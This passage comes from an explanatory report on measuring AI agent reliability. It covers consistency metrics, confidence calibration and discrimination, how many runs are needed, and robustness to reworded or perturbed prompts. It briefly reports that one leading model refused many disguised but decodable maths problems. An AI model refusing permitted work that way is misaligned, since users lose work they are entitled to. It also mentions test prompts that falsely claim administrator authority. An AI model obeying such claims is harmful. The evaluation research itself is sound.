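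An earlier version of the metric had a more serious fault. It divided the sample variance, which has K − 1 in its denominator, by p(1 − p) calculated from the same runs. For pass-or-fail results, that ratio is always K/(K − 1), or 1.25 with five runs, unless all the runs agree. Subtracting it from 1 gave a negative number, which the software replaced with zero. A task with four successes in five runs therefore scored zero, the same as one with three, and the metric amounted to the share of tasks on which every run agreed. An older page, Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)*, shows the effect. The model's score on 26 tasks is 0.538, which is 14/26 to three decimal places.

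Four readers pointed out the mistake, and the version of the paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning uses the corrected formula. Readers may still come across the old results. For example, *New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the first version, reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75%, based on the faulty metric.

### Four dimensions of reliability

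Outcome consistency is one of twelve metrics in the study by Rabanser and colleagues. They looked at how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and industrial processes, found four recurring concerns, and adapted them to AI agents.

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when nothing has changed? | Outcome; mix of actions; order of actions; resource use |
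| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Tool faults; changes to the environment; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its results? | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how much harm follows? | Compliance; harm severity |

The extra consistency metrics cover differences that a pass-or-fail result does not show. An agent that fulfills orders might check the stock before charging the customer's card on one run and afterward on the next. Both runs may succeed, but an interruption between the two steps would leave the customer charged and without goods only if the agent charged the card first. Resource consistency compares the time, money and model calls used on each run. An agent that uses 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on an identical request is hard to budget for even if it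 always succeeds.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. GAIA's 165 questions require agents to browse the web, read files and combine information over several steps. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the study used only the 26 verified ones. A wrong answer key can distort measures of reliability as well as accuracy, since an agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident when that answer is marked wrong.

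Each agent attempted each task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. Results still varied, because small rounding differences in a server's arithmetic can change a word early in a run and lead the agent to take different steps. Rabanser and colleagues warn that agents might be less reliable at the higher temperatures some need for their best accuracy. Before the final version, they blocked several ways for agents to find GAIA's answers, including copies online. An agent that looked up answers could have seemed both accurate and consistent.

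### How consistent agents are

According to Princeton University, the 15 agents' outcome consistency on the corrected metric ranges from 0.55 to 0.87, averaged over the two benchmarks. With five runs per task, a score of 0.87 means that two runs of the same task had different outcomes about 8% of the time, and a score of 0.55 means that they differed about 28% of the time.

High consistency does not imply competence. The least accurate agent, which succeeded 16.7% of the time, had an outcome consistency of 0.80 because it failed so regularly. The four most accurate agents, with accuracies between 75% and 80%, scored between 0.81 and 0.87, while agents with accuracies between 44% and 71% scored between 0.55 and 0.73. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because an agent with accuracy a cannot have an outcome consistency below (2a − 1)², which is zero at 50% accuracy, 0.36 at 80% and 0.81 at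 95%. Rabanser and colleagues designed their metrics to be independent of accuracy, but outcome consistency is only partly independent of it.

Agents were better at repeating their choice of actions than the order. Scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and from 0.58 to 0.78 for the order. Rabanser and colleagues call this a "what but not when" pattern and see it as a sign of unstable planning. However, repeating the order is a stricter requirement, since two runs with the same sequence must also have the same mix. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest this may be because larger models have more ways to solve a problem.

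A model can also be much more consistent on one benchmark than another. Princeton University's *Agent*, a page of results for GPT-5.5, lists combined consistency scores of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other. The researchers found that agents were generally more consistent on τ-bench, where actions are limited, than on GAIA, where an agent can search the web in many ways.

The study's main conclusion is that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, while overall reliability, which combines consistency, predictability and robustness, improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Safety, which the researchers score separately, improved in that recent models broke fewer rules, though incorrect charges and refunds remained common.

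The lag looks much smaller when agents are compared by how far they fall short of a perfect score. The most reliable agent in the table scores 0.87 for reliability and the least reliable 0.69, a narrow gap beside their accuracies of 74.6% and 16.7%. But the reliability scores have less room to improve, partly because almost every agent already scores above 0.8 on robustness. Comparing shortfalls allows for this. The more reliable agent's shortfall is 58% smaller than the other's in reliability and 70% smaller in accuracy, so reliability still lags.

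Newer models may be considerably more consistent, at least on some tasks. The computer-use agent built on Astra had results that varied between runs on only two of 50 tasks, which gives it an outcome consistency of 0.97 by the same formula. That is well above any agent in the Princeton study, although the tasks were different and most were easy enough for the agent to solve every time. The coding agent based on GLM-5.1 had mixed results on half its test points and would score between 0.52 and 0.68. Each result comes from a single test of one agent, so the two show that consistency still varies widely but do not establish a trend.

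### Confidence as a warning of failure

Inconsistency does less damage if an agent can warn its user when it has probably failed. Even B, whose failures nobody can predict in advance, would be easy to use if it could recognize a failed attempt afterward. The user would accept the answers B was confident about and rerun or check the rest.

Rabanser and colleagues therefore asked each agent, after it finished a task, to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The agent could look back over its whole record of the task. Other methods can estimate confidence from a model's internal probabilities, but customers of commercial models usually can't access those.

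Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it states 80% confidence. To measure this, the researchers sort tasks into ten bins by confidence and find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of successes. They average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of tasks, and subtract the result from 1.

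Discrimination measures how well an agent's confidence ratings separate its successes from its failures. It is the probability that the agent gave a higher rating to a randomly chosen task it solved than to a randomly chosen task it failed, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means that every success received a higher rating than every failure, while random ratings would score about 0.5.

The Brier score combines the two. It is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the agent's confidence as a fraction and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

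System A shows how the three can differ. Only its confidence ratings change between the rows of the table.

| A's stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every task | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 95% on the tasks it solves, 85% on the rest | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 100% on the tasks it solves, 0% on the rest | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An A that always reports 60% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a user find the 40 wrong answers. The overconfident A in the middle row is much more useful, since a user who accepts only answers rated above 90% will get 60 right answers and no wrong ones. Yet it has the lower Brier score. This affects how to read the study's results, because the overall predictability score is just the Brier score, according to Princeton University's *Methodology*.

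Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it has stagnated and in some recent models declined. Averaged over both benchmarks, the agents' calibration scores range from 0.36 to 0.93 and their discrimination scores only from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate agent, which succeeded on 80% of runs, has a discrimination score of 0.54, so its confidence is almost no help in identifying which of its answers are wrong.

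An agent's calibration score can improve even if the agent gets no better at assessing itself. For example, an agent that reports 90% confidence on every task has a calibration score of 0.5 if it succeeds 40% of the time, and 0.9 if it succeeds 80% of the time. Rising accuracy may therefore explain some of the improvement in calibration. It can't explain all of it, because Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA, which shows that its confidence ratings had also changed.

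The progress in discrimination on τ-bench also looks modest in practice. For most agents, withholding the answers they were least confident about would improve accuracy no more than withholding answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed some ability to pick out their failures. With just 26 tasks, a few lucky or unlucky ratings can change a discrimination score considerably.

### How many runs high reliability needs

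Five runs per task are enough to show that an agent is unreliable, but not that it is highly reliable. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task will succeed on all five runs 59% of the time. Even an agent with a 55% chance of success will do so about 5% of the time.

The same reasoning gives the number of runs needed to rule out a given failure rate. If a system's failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − f)^n. When f is 1% and n is 300, that chance is 4.9%, so an evaluator who sees no failures in 300 runs can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, when no failures are seen, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number of runs. Wang and colleagues apply the same rule to successes to set their threshold for calling a model incapable.

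Demonstrating a lower failure rate takes many more runs. Rabanser and colleagues argue that autonomous agents in high-stakes work need a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999% before unpredictable failures stop mattering. Demonstrating a 99.9% success rate would take about 3,000 runs without a failure, and demonstrating 99.999% would take about 300,000. Even one failure increases the number of runs needed. An evaluator who sees one failure needs about 475 runs in total to show that the failure rate is below 1%.

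The calculation also depends on which runs are independent. For a system like B, repeated runs of a few tasks count toward the 300, but for one like A the evaluator needs 300 different tasks. Passing each of the 26 tasks of τ-bench on all five attempts would put a system's failure rate below about 2% if all 130 runs were independent, but only below about 11% if failures depended only on the task.

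Those tasks must also resemble the ones the agent will be given in use. Reliability engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain that this definition is hard to apply to AI agents because there is no agreed list of the requests an agent will receive, its software and data keep changing, and it is not always clear what counts as a failure, such as when an agent gets the right result in an unsafe way. They present their metrics as a practical starting point until researchers can specify these things. A test of 3,000 runs is therefore strong evidence about performance on the tested tasks, but weaker evidence about performance with a new group of customers or the next version of the model.

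### Is reliability a separate goal?

Two agents with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter to users, as A and B do. Critics might object that reliability will come automatically as systems become more capable, since a system that never fails is perfectly consistent and can truthfully report 100% confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but consider it irrelevant to current agents, which are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They expect this to remain true because researchers keep making harder benchmarks.

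They also list reasons they could be wrong. People might tolerate a 1% error rate even if the errors were unpredictable. Reliability might also be improving quickly enough, even if accuracy is improving faster. If the current trend continued linearly, reliability would be perfect within about three years, though they doubt progress will be linear. They expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

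The objection is stronger for some metrics than for others. Accuracy sets a lower limit on outcome consistency. An agent with 99% accuracy must score at least 0.96, so measuring its consistency separately would add little. Accuracy sets no such limit on discrimination, so the same agent may still fail to distinguish the 1% of its answers that are wrong. Its users may also stop checking its answers because it is so often right.

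Consistency can also be undesirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be of little use, and an agent that always followed the same plan might miss a better one or get stuck at an obstacle. A model also has to try different approaches during training to discover which ones work. Rabanser and colleagues reply that their scores form a profile to be interpreted according to each application's needs, and that users can give a dimension less weight or leave it out. They also suggest that agents might explore many strategies during development and then follow a fixed plan once deployed.

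This objection applies mainly to the metrics for actions, and much less to outcome consistency. A brainstorming tool can produce different ideas on every run and still have an outcome consistency of 1 if the ideas are good each time. Varying outcomes are an advantage only when someone can check the results and try again. Rabanser and colleagues similarly distinguish agents that assist a person, who can discard a bad result, from agents that act alone. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant, but they don't consider it ready to work unsupervised.

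## Robustness to small changes in the task

System C's score falls from 60 to 30 when evaluators reword its tasks. Evaluators find weaknesses like this by using perturbations, which are controlled changes to a task, its wording or its surroundings. Accuracy may fall after a perturbation because the system is fragile, but also because its results vary from run to run, the marking program could not read its answer, or the change damaged the question.

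### Edits that should change the answer and edits that should not

Many small changes to a task preserve its meaning, so the correct answer stays the same. An evaluator can paraphrase a question, introduce typos, change the layout or add irrelevant text, and a robust system will still give the same answer. Other small changes should change the answer. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Rice beat Texas, even though they were the best team", where "they" means Texas. If the sentence instead begins "Rice did not beat Texas", "they" means Rice. A system that answers "Texas" both times has missed the negation.

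Evaluators need to test both edits that should change the answer and edits that shouldn't. A program that called every film review positive would pass any test in which the answer should stay the same, and a program that changed its answer after every edit would do well only when the answer should change. When Otmakhova and colleagues tested six language models on spotting contradictions in dialogue, spelling changes moved scores by less than 4 points on a weighted scale, while negations lowered them by 19 to 30 points. The models seemed to be checking whether the last line used the same words as the rest of the conversation, which is unreliable when someone has inserted "not".

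In 2020, CheckList, a testing framework by Ribeiro and colleagues, already distinguished invariance tests, in which a prediction should stay the same, from directional tests, in which it should move in a known direction. The same year, Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets, for which experts make small edits to benchmark items, usually changing the right answer.

GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues released in 2024, turns grade-school word problems from the benchmark GSM8K into templates. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) explains that each new problem keeps the template but has different names and quantities. The same method still solves the problem, though the answer changes with the numbers. Models often did worse on the new versions, which suggests that they had memorized some of the originals. Adding a single clause that seemed relevant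 but was not cut accuracy by up to 65%, as Golsefid (2026) recounts in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*. MATH-Perturb, by Huang and colleagues (2025), compared two kinds of edits to competition problems, simple ones and hard ones that change a problem enough that the original method no longer works.

Later models cope much better with some changes of this kind. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) disguised problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, in 13 ways, such as reversing the word order or alternating the words of two problems, and told the model how to decode the text. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro largely withstood the disguises. Claude 4.6 Opus was the exception among the leading models because it refused to attempt many of the disguised problems. Models with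 downloadable weights were less robust, with average losses in accuracy of up to 54%.

Golikov and colleagues did not change the numbers because a model that fails on new numbers may just have made an arithmetic mistake. Their method has a similar ambiguity, because the model must also decode the scrambled problem and may fail at that before attempting the mathematics.

### Measuring the effect of a change

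The simplest measure is the accuracy drop, which is accuracy on the original items minus accuracy on the perturbed ones. The accuracy ratio divides the second accuracy by the first. C's drop is 30 points and its ratio is 0.5. Rabanser and colleagues use a ratio of this kind to score agents on reworded instructions.

These measures can rank systems' fragility differently. If one system falls from 90% to 80% and another from 50% to 40%, both drop 10 points, but their ratios are 0.89 and 0.80, so the weaker system looks more fragile by ratio. Otmakhova and colleagues instead treat a loss as more serious in a strong system. They multiply the change by log(original accuracy)/log(100), which gives −9.8 for the stronger system and −8.5 for the weaker one. This makes sense for a user who counts errors, since the stronger system now makes twice as many and the weaker one only a fifth more. A user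 who cares about the share of original successes that remain would prefer the ratio.

An evaluator who tests several wordings can report the range, the best accuracy minus the worst. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) gave nine models the same questions under ten prompts. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer options, the range was between 1.3 and 15.2 points, depending on the model. The researchers left one prompt out of these figures to avoid exaggerating the range, because it sharply lowered every model's score. Adding wordings can widen the range but never narrow it, so a range from three prompts is not comparable with a range from ten.

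Even the order of the answer options can change the measured gap between two models. Nalbandyan and colleagues rearranged the options so that the right answer always had the same letter, then repeated the test for each letter. Llama 3.1 405B scored 70.5% to Llama 3.1 70B's 69.5% with one letter, and 75% to 63% with another.

Drop, ratio and range all compare totals. The flip rate compares results item by item, and is the share of items that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions, and rewording them causes 50 flips in each direction:

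| | Right after rewording | Wrong after rewording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right originally | 750 | 50 | 800 |
| Wrong originally | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

If a model's accuracy is 80% both before and after a change to the task, the drop is 0, the ratio is 1 and the range is 0. Yet 10% of its results may have changed, with 5% of items going from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. In general, the drop is the share of items lost minus the share gained, while the flip rate is the sum of the two. The flip rate is therefore at least as large as the drop, and it can be high even when the drop is small.

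The direction of the flips also matters. This system lost 50 of its 800 right answers (about 6%) and corrected 50 of its 200 wrong ones (25%). A user who had checked the 800 right answers and come to rely on them would notice only the losses.

### Flips behind steady scores

Real models show the same pattern. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) paraphrased factual and mathematical questions for 13 models, with random sampling turned off. They compared each model's answer to the original wording with its most common answer across all the wordings. Accuracy typically changed by 0 to 5 points, but for some models the grade changed on as many as 23% of questions.

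Some of those changes are between answering wrongly and declining to answer. The factual questions were graded correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a move between any two grades counts as a change. GPT-3.5's grade changed on 21.8% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. It was right on 9.1% of all the questions in their original wording and on 6.8% by majority vote across wordings, so at most 15.9% can have changed to or from correct. The other changes, on at least 5.9% of all the questions, must have been between incorrect and not attempted.

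Results can also flip by chance, as they do with system B. To attribute flips to the perturbation, an evaluator has to show that results change more with it than they would without it.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, designed their experiment around this problem. They placed irrelevant text before questions from four benchmarks and tested eight models. The text was about 10,000 tokens of made-up words, random strings of letters with no meaning. Each model answered each question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it, twice for each of ten different texts. This gave two success rates for every question, from which the researchers calculated:

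instability = mean over questions of |success rate with the text − success rate without it|

The bars mean that gains and losses both count as positive. If one question goes from 90% to 40% and another from 40% to 90%, the average change is zero and the instability is 50%. A companion measure, worst-tail degradation, is the average fall among the 10% of questions that suffered most. Both measures would be above zero by chance alone. To estimate by how much, the researchers repeatedly drew samples from the runs without extra text and treated some of them as if they had it. They then subtracted the result. These are the corrected figures for five of the models on MMLU-Pro, in percentage points apart from the original accuracy:

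| Model | Original accuracy | Change in accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's overall accuracy hardly changed, but its success rate fell by an average of 16 points on the 10% of questions with the largest drops. Success rates on most questions barely changed, and those 10% and the 10% with the largest gains accounted for 88.3% of the total change.

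The effects of the extra text on individual questions had essentially no correlation between models, so evaluators can't compile a single list of fragile questions that applies to every model. A model's inconsistency on a question without the extra text modestly predicted whether its performance on that question would change, but not whether it would improve or worsen.

These models were tested with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, which probably makes them look more fragile than they are in ordinary use. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to work step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. A little reasoning also helped GPT-5.4 a great deal, but more did not always help further. But the measure can also understate instability, because it averages the ten texts before comparing. A question that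 five texts made easier and five made harder could appear perfectly stable.

Random web pages and earlier questions and answers also caused instability when placed before a question, so the effect is not limited to unrealistic inputs such as 10,000 tokens of gibberish. Ten tokens of made-up words were enough to cause it. Agents may face the same problem because their working records are full of old search results and error messages, and one altered decision in the middle of a task can affect everything that follows.

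### How much of the variation comes from wording

Some items are hard for a model in any wording, and others depend on the wording. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, try to separate these two sources of variation. They record each result as 1 for right and 0 for wrong, then divide the total variance into two parts:

total variance = variance between items' average results + average variance within items

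A brittleness score is the variance within tasks, which comes from their different wordings, divided by the total variance. System C succeeds on 30 tasks in both wordings, on 30 in only one and on 40 in neither. Its variance is 0.1725 between tasks and 0.075 within them, so wording accounts for 30% of the total. System A's results never change between wordings, so its score is zero.

If an evaluator ran B once on each of many wordings, its random successes and failures would appear as variance within items, and its brittleness score would approach 100% even though wording has no effect on B. Romanou and colleagues also ran each wording only once. They assume that randomness was small and describe their figures as upper bounds on the effect of wording.

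On this measure, wording accounts for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models tested and for more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Wording can account for half of the variance while affecting far fewer than half of the items. For example, a model that always answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and gets the other 100 right in half of their wordings has an accuracy of 95% and a brittleness score of 53%, although wording affects only a tenth of its items. C scores only 30%, even though wording affects three times as many of its items. The score can therefore rise as a model masters a benchmark, because few items remain that it always fails.

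Accuracy drops are easier to interpret. The table gives the drop in percentage points for four of the eight models, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, under the most damaging change of each type.

| Model | Typos, spacing, missing words | Padding around the prompt | Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
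| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The largest drop, 21.6 points, occurred in a small, older model and was caused by putting quotation marks around the prompt. Some of that drop may have little to do with the model's ability to answer questions. When the prompt also contained worked examples, the quotation marks lowered the same model's accuracy to 10.7%, well below chance on questions with four or five options. Brittlebench counts only answers inside a specified tag, so the model probably often left out the tag or filled it in wrongly.

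*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compared the rankings of four open-weight models under 12 prompt templates. With rigid matching of answers, the rankings had an average correlation of only 0.31. When a language model judged whether each answer was right in substance, the correlation rose to 0.92. Rigid matching is still appropriate if the user's software can read only one format, since an answer it can't read is useless.

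Paraphrasing the questions in Brittlebench hurt most models' performance only slightly. These models may be robust to paraphrasing, but Romanou and colleagues point out that GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier by standardizing their language. Paraphrases written by people might be harder.

Perturbations can also change which model appears best. A single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, counting swaps between models that were almost tied. Paraphrasing changed the ranking much less than quotation marks or blank lines did. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) similarly found that paraphrasing benchmark questions lowered scores but left rankings largely stable.

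### A ladder of severity

Most of these studies apply each change at one strength, which shows whether a model fails but not how large a change it can handle. Golsefid perturbs each of the 100 grade-school problems behind GSM-Symbolic in seven ways, called families, at five levels of severity.

A language model first writes candidate versions of each problem. Automatic checks then reject those that alter the numbers or the meaning. Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 passed. For five of the families, a program assigns the level by measuring how much of the text has changed:

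severity = 1 − 2M/T

Severity is 1 − 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the two versions. Adding 300 characters of irrelevant text to a 200-character problem gives a severity of 1 − 400/700, or 0.43. Each family has its own bands for converting severity into levels. A version generated for level 3 that measures as level 2 counts as level 2. The levels for conflicting instructions depend instead on how forceful the added instruction is, from a mild "perhaps" to a false claim of administrator authority.

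Golsefid summarizes each model's results with a collapse point, the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's own accuracy on the original problems. The strongest model, o4-mini, started at 98%, so its threshold is about 78%. Phi-4-mini started at 72%, which puts its threshold at about 58%. A fixed threshold of 70% would have made Phi-4-mini look fragile after a loss of about two percentage points.

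| Family | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | none | none | none | none |
| Typos and corrupted text | none | none | none | 2 |
| Formatting | none | none | none | none |
| Irrelevant sentences | none | none | 1 | none |
| Extra on-topic material | none | none | 3 | none |
| Conflicting instructions | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Unanswerable questions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

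No model's accuracy collapsed when the problems were reworded. The two strongest models also stayed accurate when irrelevant sentences were added, the kind of change that had caused large losses in GSM-Symbolic. GPT-4o mini was more accurate than Phi-4-mini on the original problems but much worse at ignoring distractions, a difference that a single robustness score would hide.

The exact collapse points are less reliable than the overall pattern. Each family has on average only about 80 to 160 tests per level, so a result close to the 80% threshold could fall on either side of it by chance. The collapse points also depend on the choice of threshold, and a stricter one would move some of them to lower levels.

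Unlike in the other families, the right answer changes in the last one, because each question has been made unanswerable. The model should refuse or point out the problem, and a judge model grades its response on a four-point rubric. The models flagged 92% to 95% of questions with missing information. But when a question rested on an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini scored only 7% or 8%, because they usually did the arithmetic and returned a number. Phi-4-mini, the weakest on the original problems, scored 47%.

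The instruction to return a final numerical answer, which every model received, may have contributed. It can't be the whole explanation, because the models still objected under the same instruction when information was missing.

The unanswerable questions also distort the study's overall results. When Golsefid pools all the families, accuracy declines gently up to level 4 and then falls steeply at level 5, to 65% for o4-mini and between 41% and 46% for the others. But the five "levels" of unanswerable questions are different types of question, and their order does not represent increasing strength, as Golsefid acknowledges. Impossible premises are number 5 and cause much of the fall, which would have appeared at level 1 if Golsefid had numbered them 1. The pooled results therefore don't show that models can tolerate perturbation up to a breaking point. For the same reason, a collapse at level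 3 on unanswerable questions doesn't mean that a model withstood a weaker version of the same perturbation.

### Checking that the task is still the same

All of these results assume that the answer in the key is still correct for the perturbed question. If a paraphrase drops a condition and this changes the answer, a model that answers the new question correctly will be marked wrong and look fragile.

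Test makers usually combine several checks on their paraphrases. Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write the paraphrases and discarded those that shared too many words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether the two versions requested the same information, and a separate model checked that each version entailed the other. People reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the pipeline on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset. If even a few percent of the paraphrases changed the question, they could still account for some of the flips.

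Checking entailment in only one direction is weaker than checking both, because text that adds a condition can still entail the original. Golsefid checks only that the new version entails the old one, and relies on a judge model to catch unwanted additions. The study did not compare the judge's decisions with human judgments, and lists this as a limitation.

Brittlebench's estimate of how many altered questions remain answerable may depend on who judges them. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-5 to check 2,400 questions with typos, missing words, merged words or split words, and it found that only five had lost information needed for the answer, a preservation rate of 99.8%. Three experts labeled a smaller sample, and their labels matched GPT-5's in 94% of cases. If GPT-5 approved almost all of that sample too, the experts must have rejected about 6% of it. Damage on that scale could explain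 much of the 4 to 5 points that Claude Opus 4.5 lost to typos and missing words.

A perturbation can also damage the answer without making the question unclear. When Romanou and colleagues split words in programming tasks, models copied the broken words into their code, which then failed to run. Qwen3 32B's score fell from 37% to below 1% under word-level changes. Whether this counts as fragility depends on whether a programmer would want the names in the prompt copied exactly.

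Some changes are harder for a language model to make correctly than others. Otmakhova and colleagues had GPT-4o produce 14 types of edit and asked crowdworkers to check them. Over 70% of the edits were acceptable for ten of the types, but only 50% to 63% were acceptable for the other four, which included swapping who did what to whom.

Automatic checks are least reliable when somebody is searching for wordings that make a model fail. Such a search tends to find broken questions as well as difficult ones, because both produce wrong answers. In *SPARTA* (2025), which tests models that pick out objects in images, researchers labeled 310 pairs of original and adversarial prompts by hand and found that their automatic detector often accepted prompts that were not true paraphrases. Most of the mistakes were among pairs it had given its highest score, and some of the prompts read like riddles.

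If a program can undo the changes to a problem, the test maker doesn't have to judge whether the new version means the same thing. Golikov and colleagues used a script to confirm that they could recover the original text of every disguised problem. This guarantees that no information is missing, though the disguised problem may be harder to read.

Strict checks tend to remove unusual phrasings along with faulty ones. Because real users write unusual phrasings, Faghih and colleagues regard their measurements as a conservative estimate of the variation users would see.

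### Does robustness come with mastery?

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that models become robust to harmless changes in a task as they master it. On this view, robustness depends mainly on the combination of model and task, and researchers may not need to put so much effort into measuring it separately.

The researchers tested nine open-weight models on 100 examples from each of six datasets. Each example appeared in 24 configurations, which varied the paraphrase, the number of worked examples, random noise in the prompt and the temperature. They counted a model as robust on an example only if it gave the same answer in all 24. Across all model-dataset pairs, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness. On IMDB, where models classify film reviews as positive or negative, accuracy was between 95% and 97%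 and robustness between 81% and 94%. An independent benchmark of questions about tables showed a similar relationship, with a correlation of 0.91.

High accuracy does not guarantee such robustness. A model that was right 96% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would answer all 24 versions correctly only 38% of the time. The models did much better because their errors were concentrated on the same reviews, so they resembled A more than B. This finding is weaker than it may seem, since some reviews are bound to be harder than others.

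The measure also counts giving the same wrong answer 24 times as robust. The table benchmark has a similar weakness, although it scores robustness by how much a model's score varies on each example. On one of its datasets, about financial reports, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest accuracy of 14 models (4%) and the highest robustness (63%).

Much of the correlation comes from comparing very different tasks. Average accuracy ranged from 97% on IMDB to 45% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Across a range that wide, accuracy and robustness can be strongly correlated even when models with similar accuracy differ greatly in robustness. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy, but their robustness was 78% and 56%, respectively. Nalbandyan and colleagues also found that accuracy and agreement across prompts rise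 together. In their tests, however, Llama 3.1 70B was 6.6 points more accurate than Llama 3 70B on MMLU-Pro but no more consistent in its answers.

Improving a model does not always make it more robust. Zhang and colleagues compared Gemma 4 12B before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Accuracy on MMLU rose from 58.5% to 78.5%, but instability under irrelevant text also rose, from 6.7 to 8.4 points, and worst-tail degradation rose from 24.5 to 40.7 points.

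These findings are compatible with the claim about mastery if that claim applies mainly to tasks that a model has nearly perfected. Every flip requires a wrong answer in one of the two wordings, so a model that scores 96% in both can flip on at most 8% of items, while one that scores 80% in both can flip on up to 40%. Zhang and colleagues found most of their hidden changes on benchmarks where models scored about 80% or less, and where many flips were therefore possible.

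Even robustness of 81% to 94% on IMDB means that 6% to 19% of reviews received different answers in different configurations, although the temperature changes may have caused some of these differences. A company sorting film reviews could reasonably accept that and skip further testing. The evidence does not yet support skipping it for agents, because Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested only short prompts and say that their conclusions may not extend to models that use tools.

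## What scattered failures show about understanding

Poor results on robustness tests do not by themselves show that a system lacks any understanding of the task, although researchers and commentators often draw that conclusion.

### The argument from fragility

The reasoning usually runs like this:

1. A competent system answers alike whenever the relevant features of a task are alike.
2. The perturbation left those features alone.
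3. The system's answers changed by more than chance would explain.
4. So the system lacks the competence.

If the first premise were literally true, most people would lack most of their abilities, because competent people also slip for irrelevant reasons, as Kevin the vase expert does in bad light. A more plausible premise is that a competent system rarely changes its answer for irrelevant reasons, but then someone has to decide how rarely. When Zhang and colleagues put gibberish before MMLU-Pro questions, GPT-5.5's chance of success changed by an average of only 2.4 points per question, which looks like an occasional slip. System C lost half its successes after rewording, which is too many to look like occasional slips.

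The second premise can be false because a change that looks harmless may make a question longer, more ambiguous or harder. Which features are relevant also depends on the competence in dispute. Putting ten thousand tokens of gibberish before a physics question doesn't change the physics, but the model then has to find the question. If it answers wrongly, it may know the physics but be bad at ignoring distractions.

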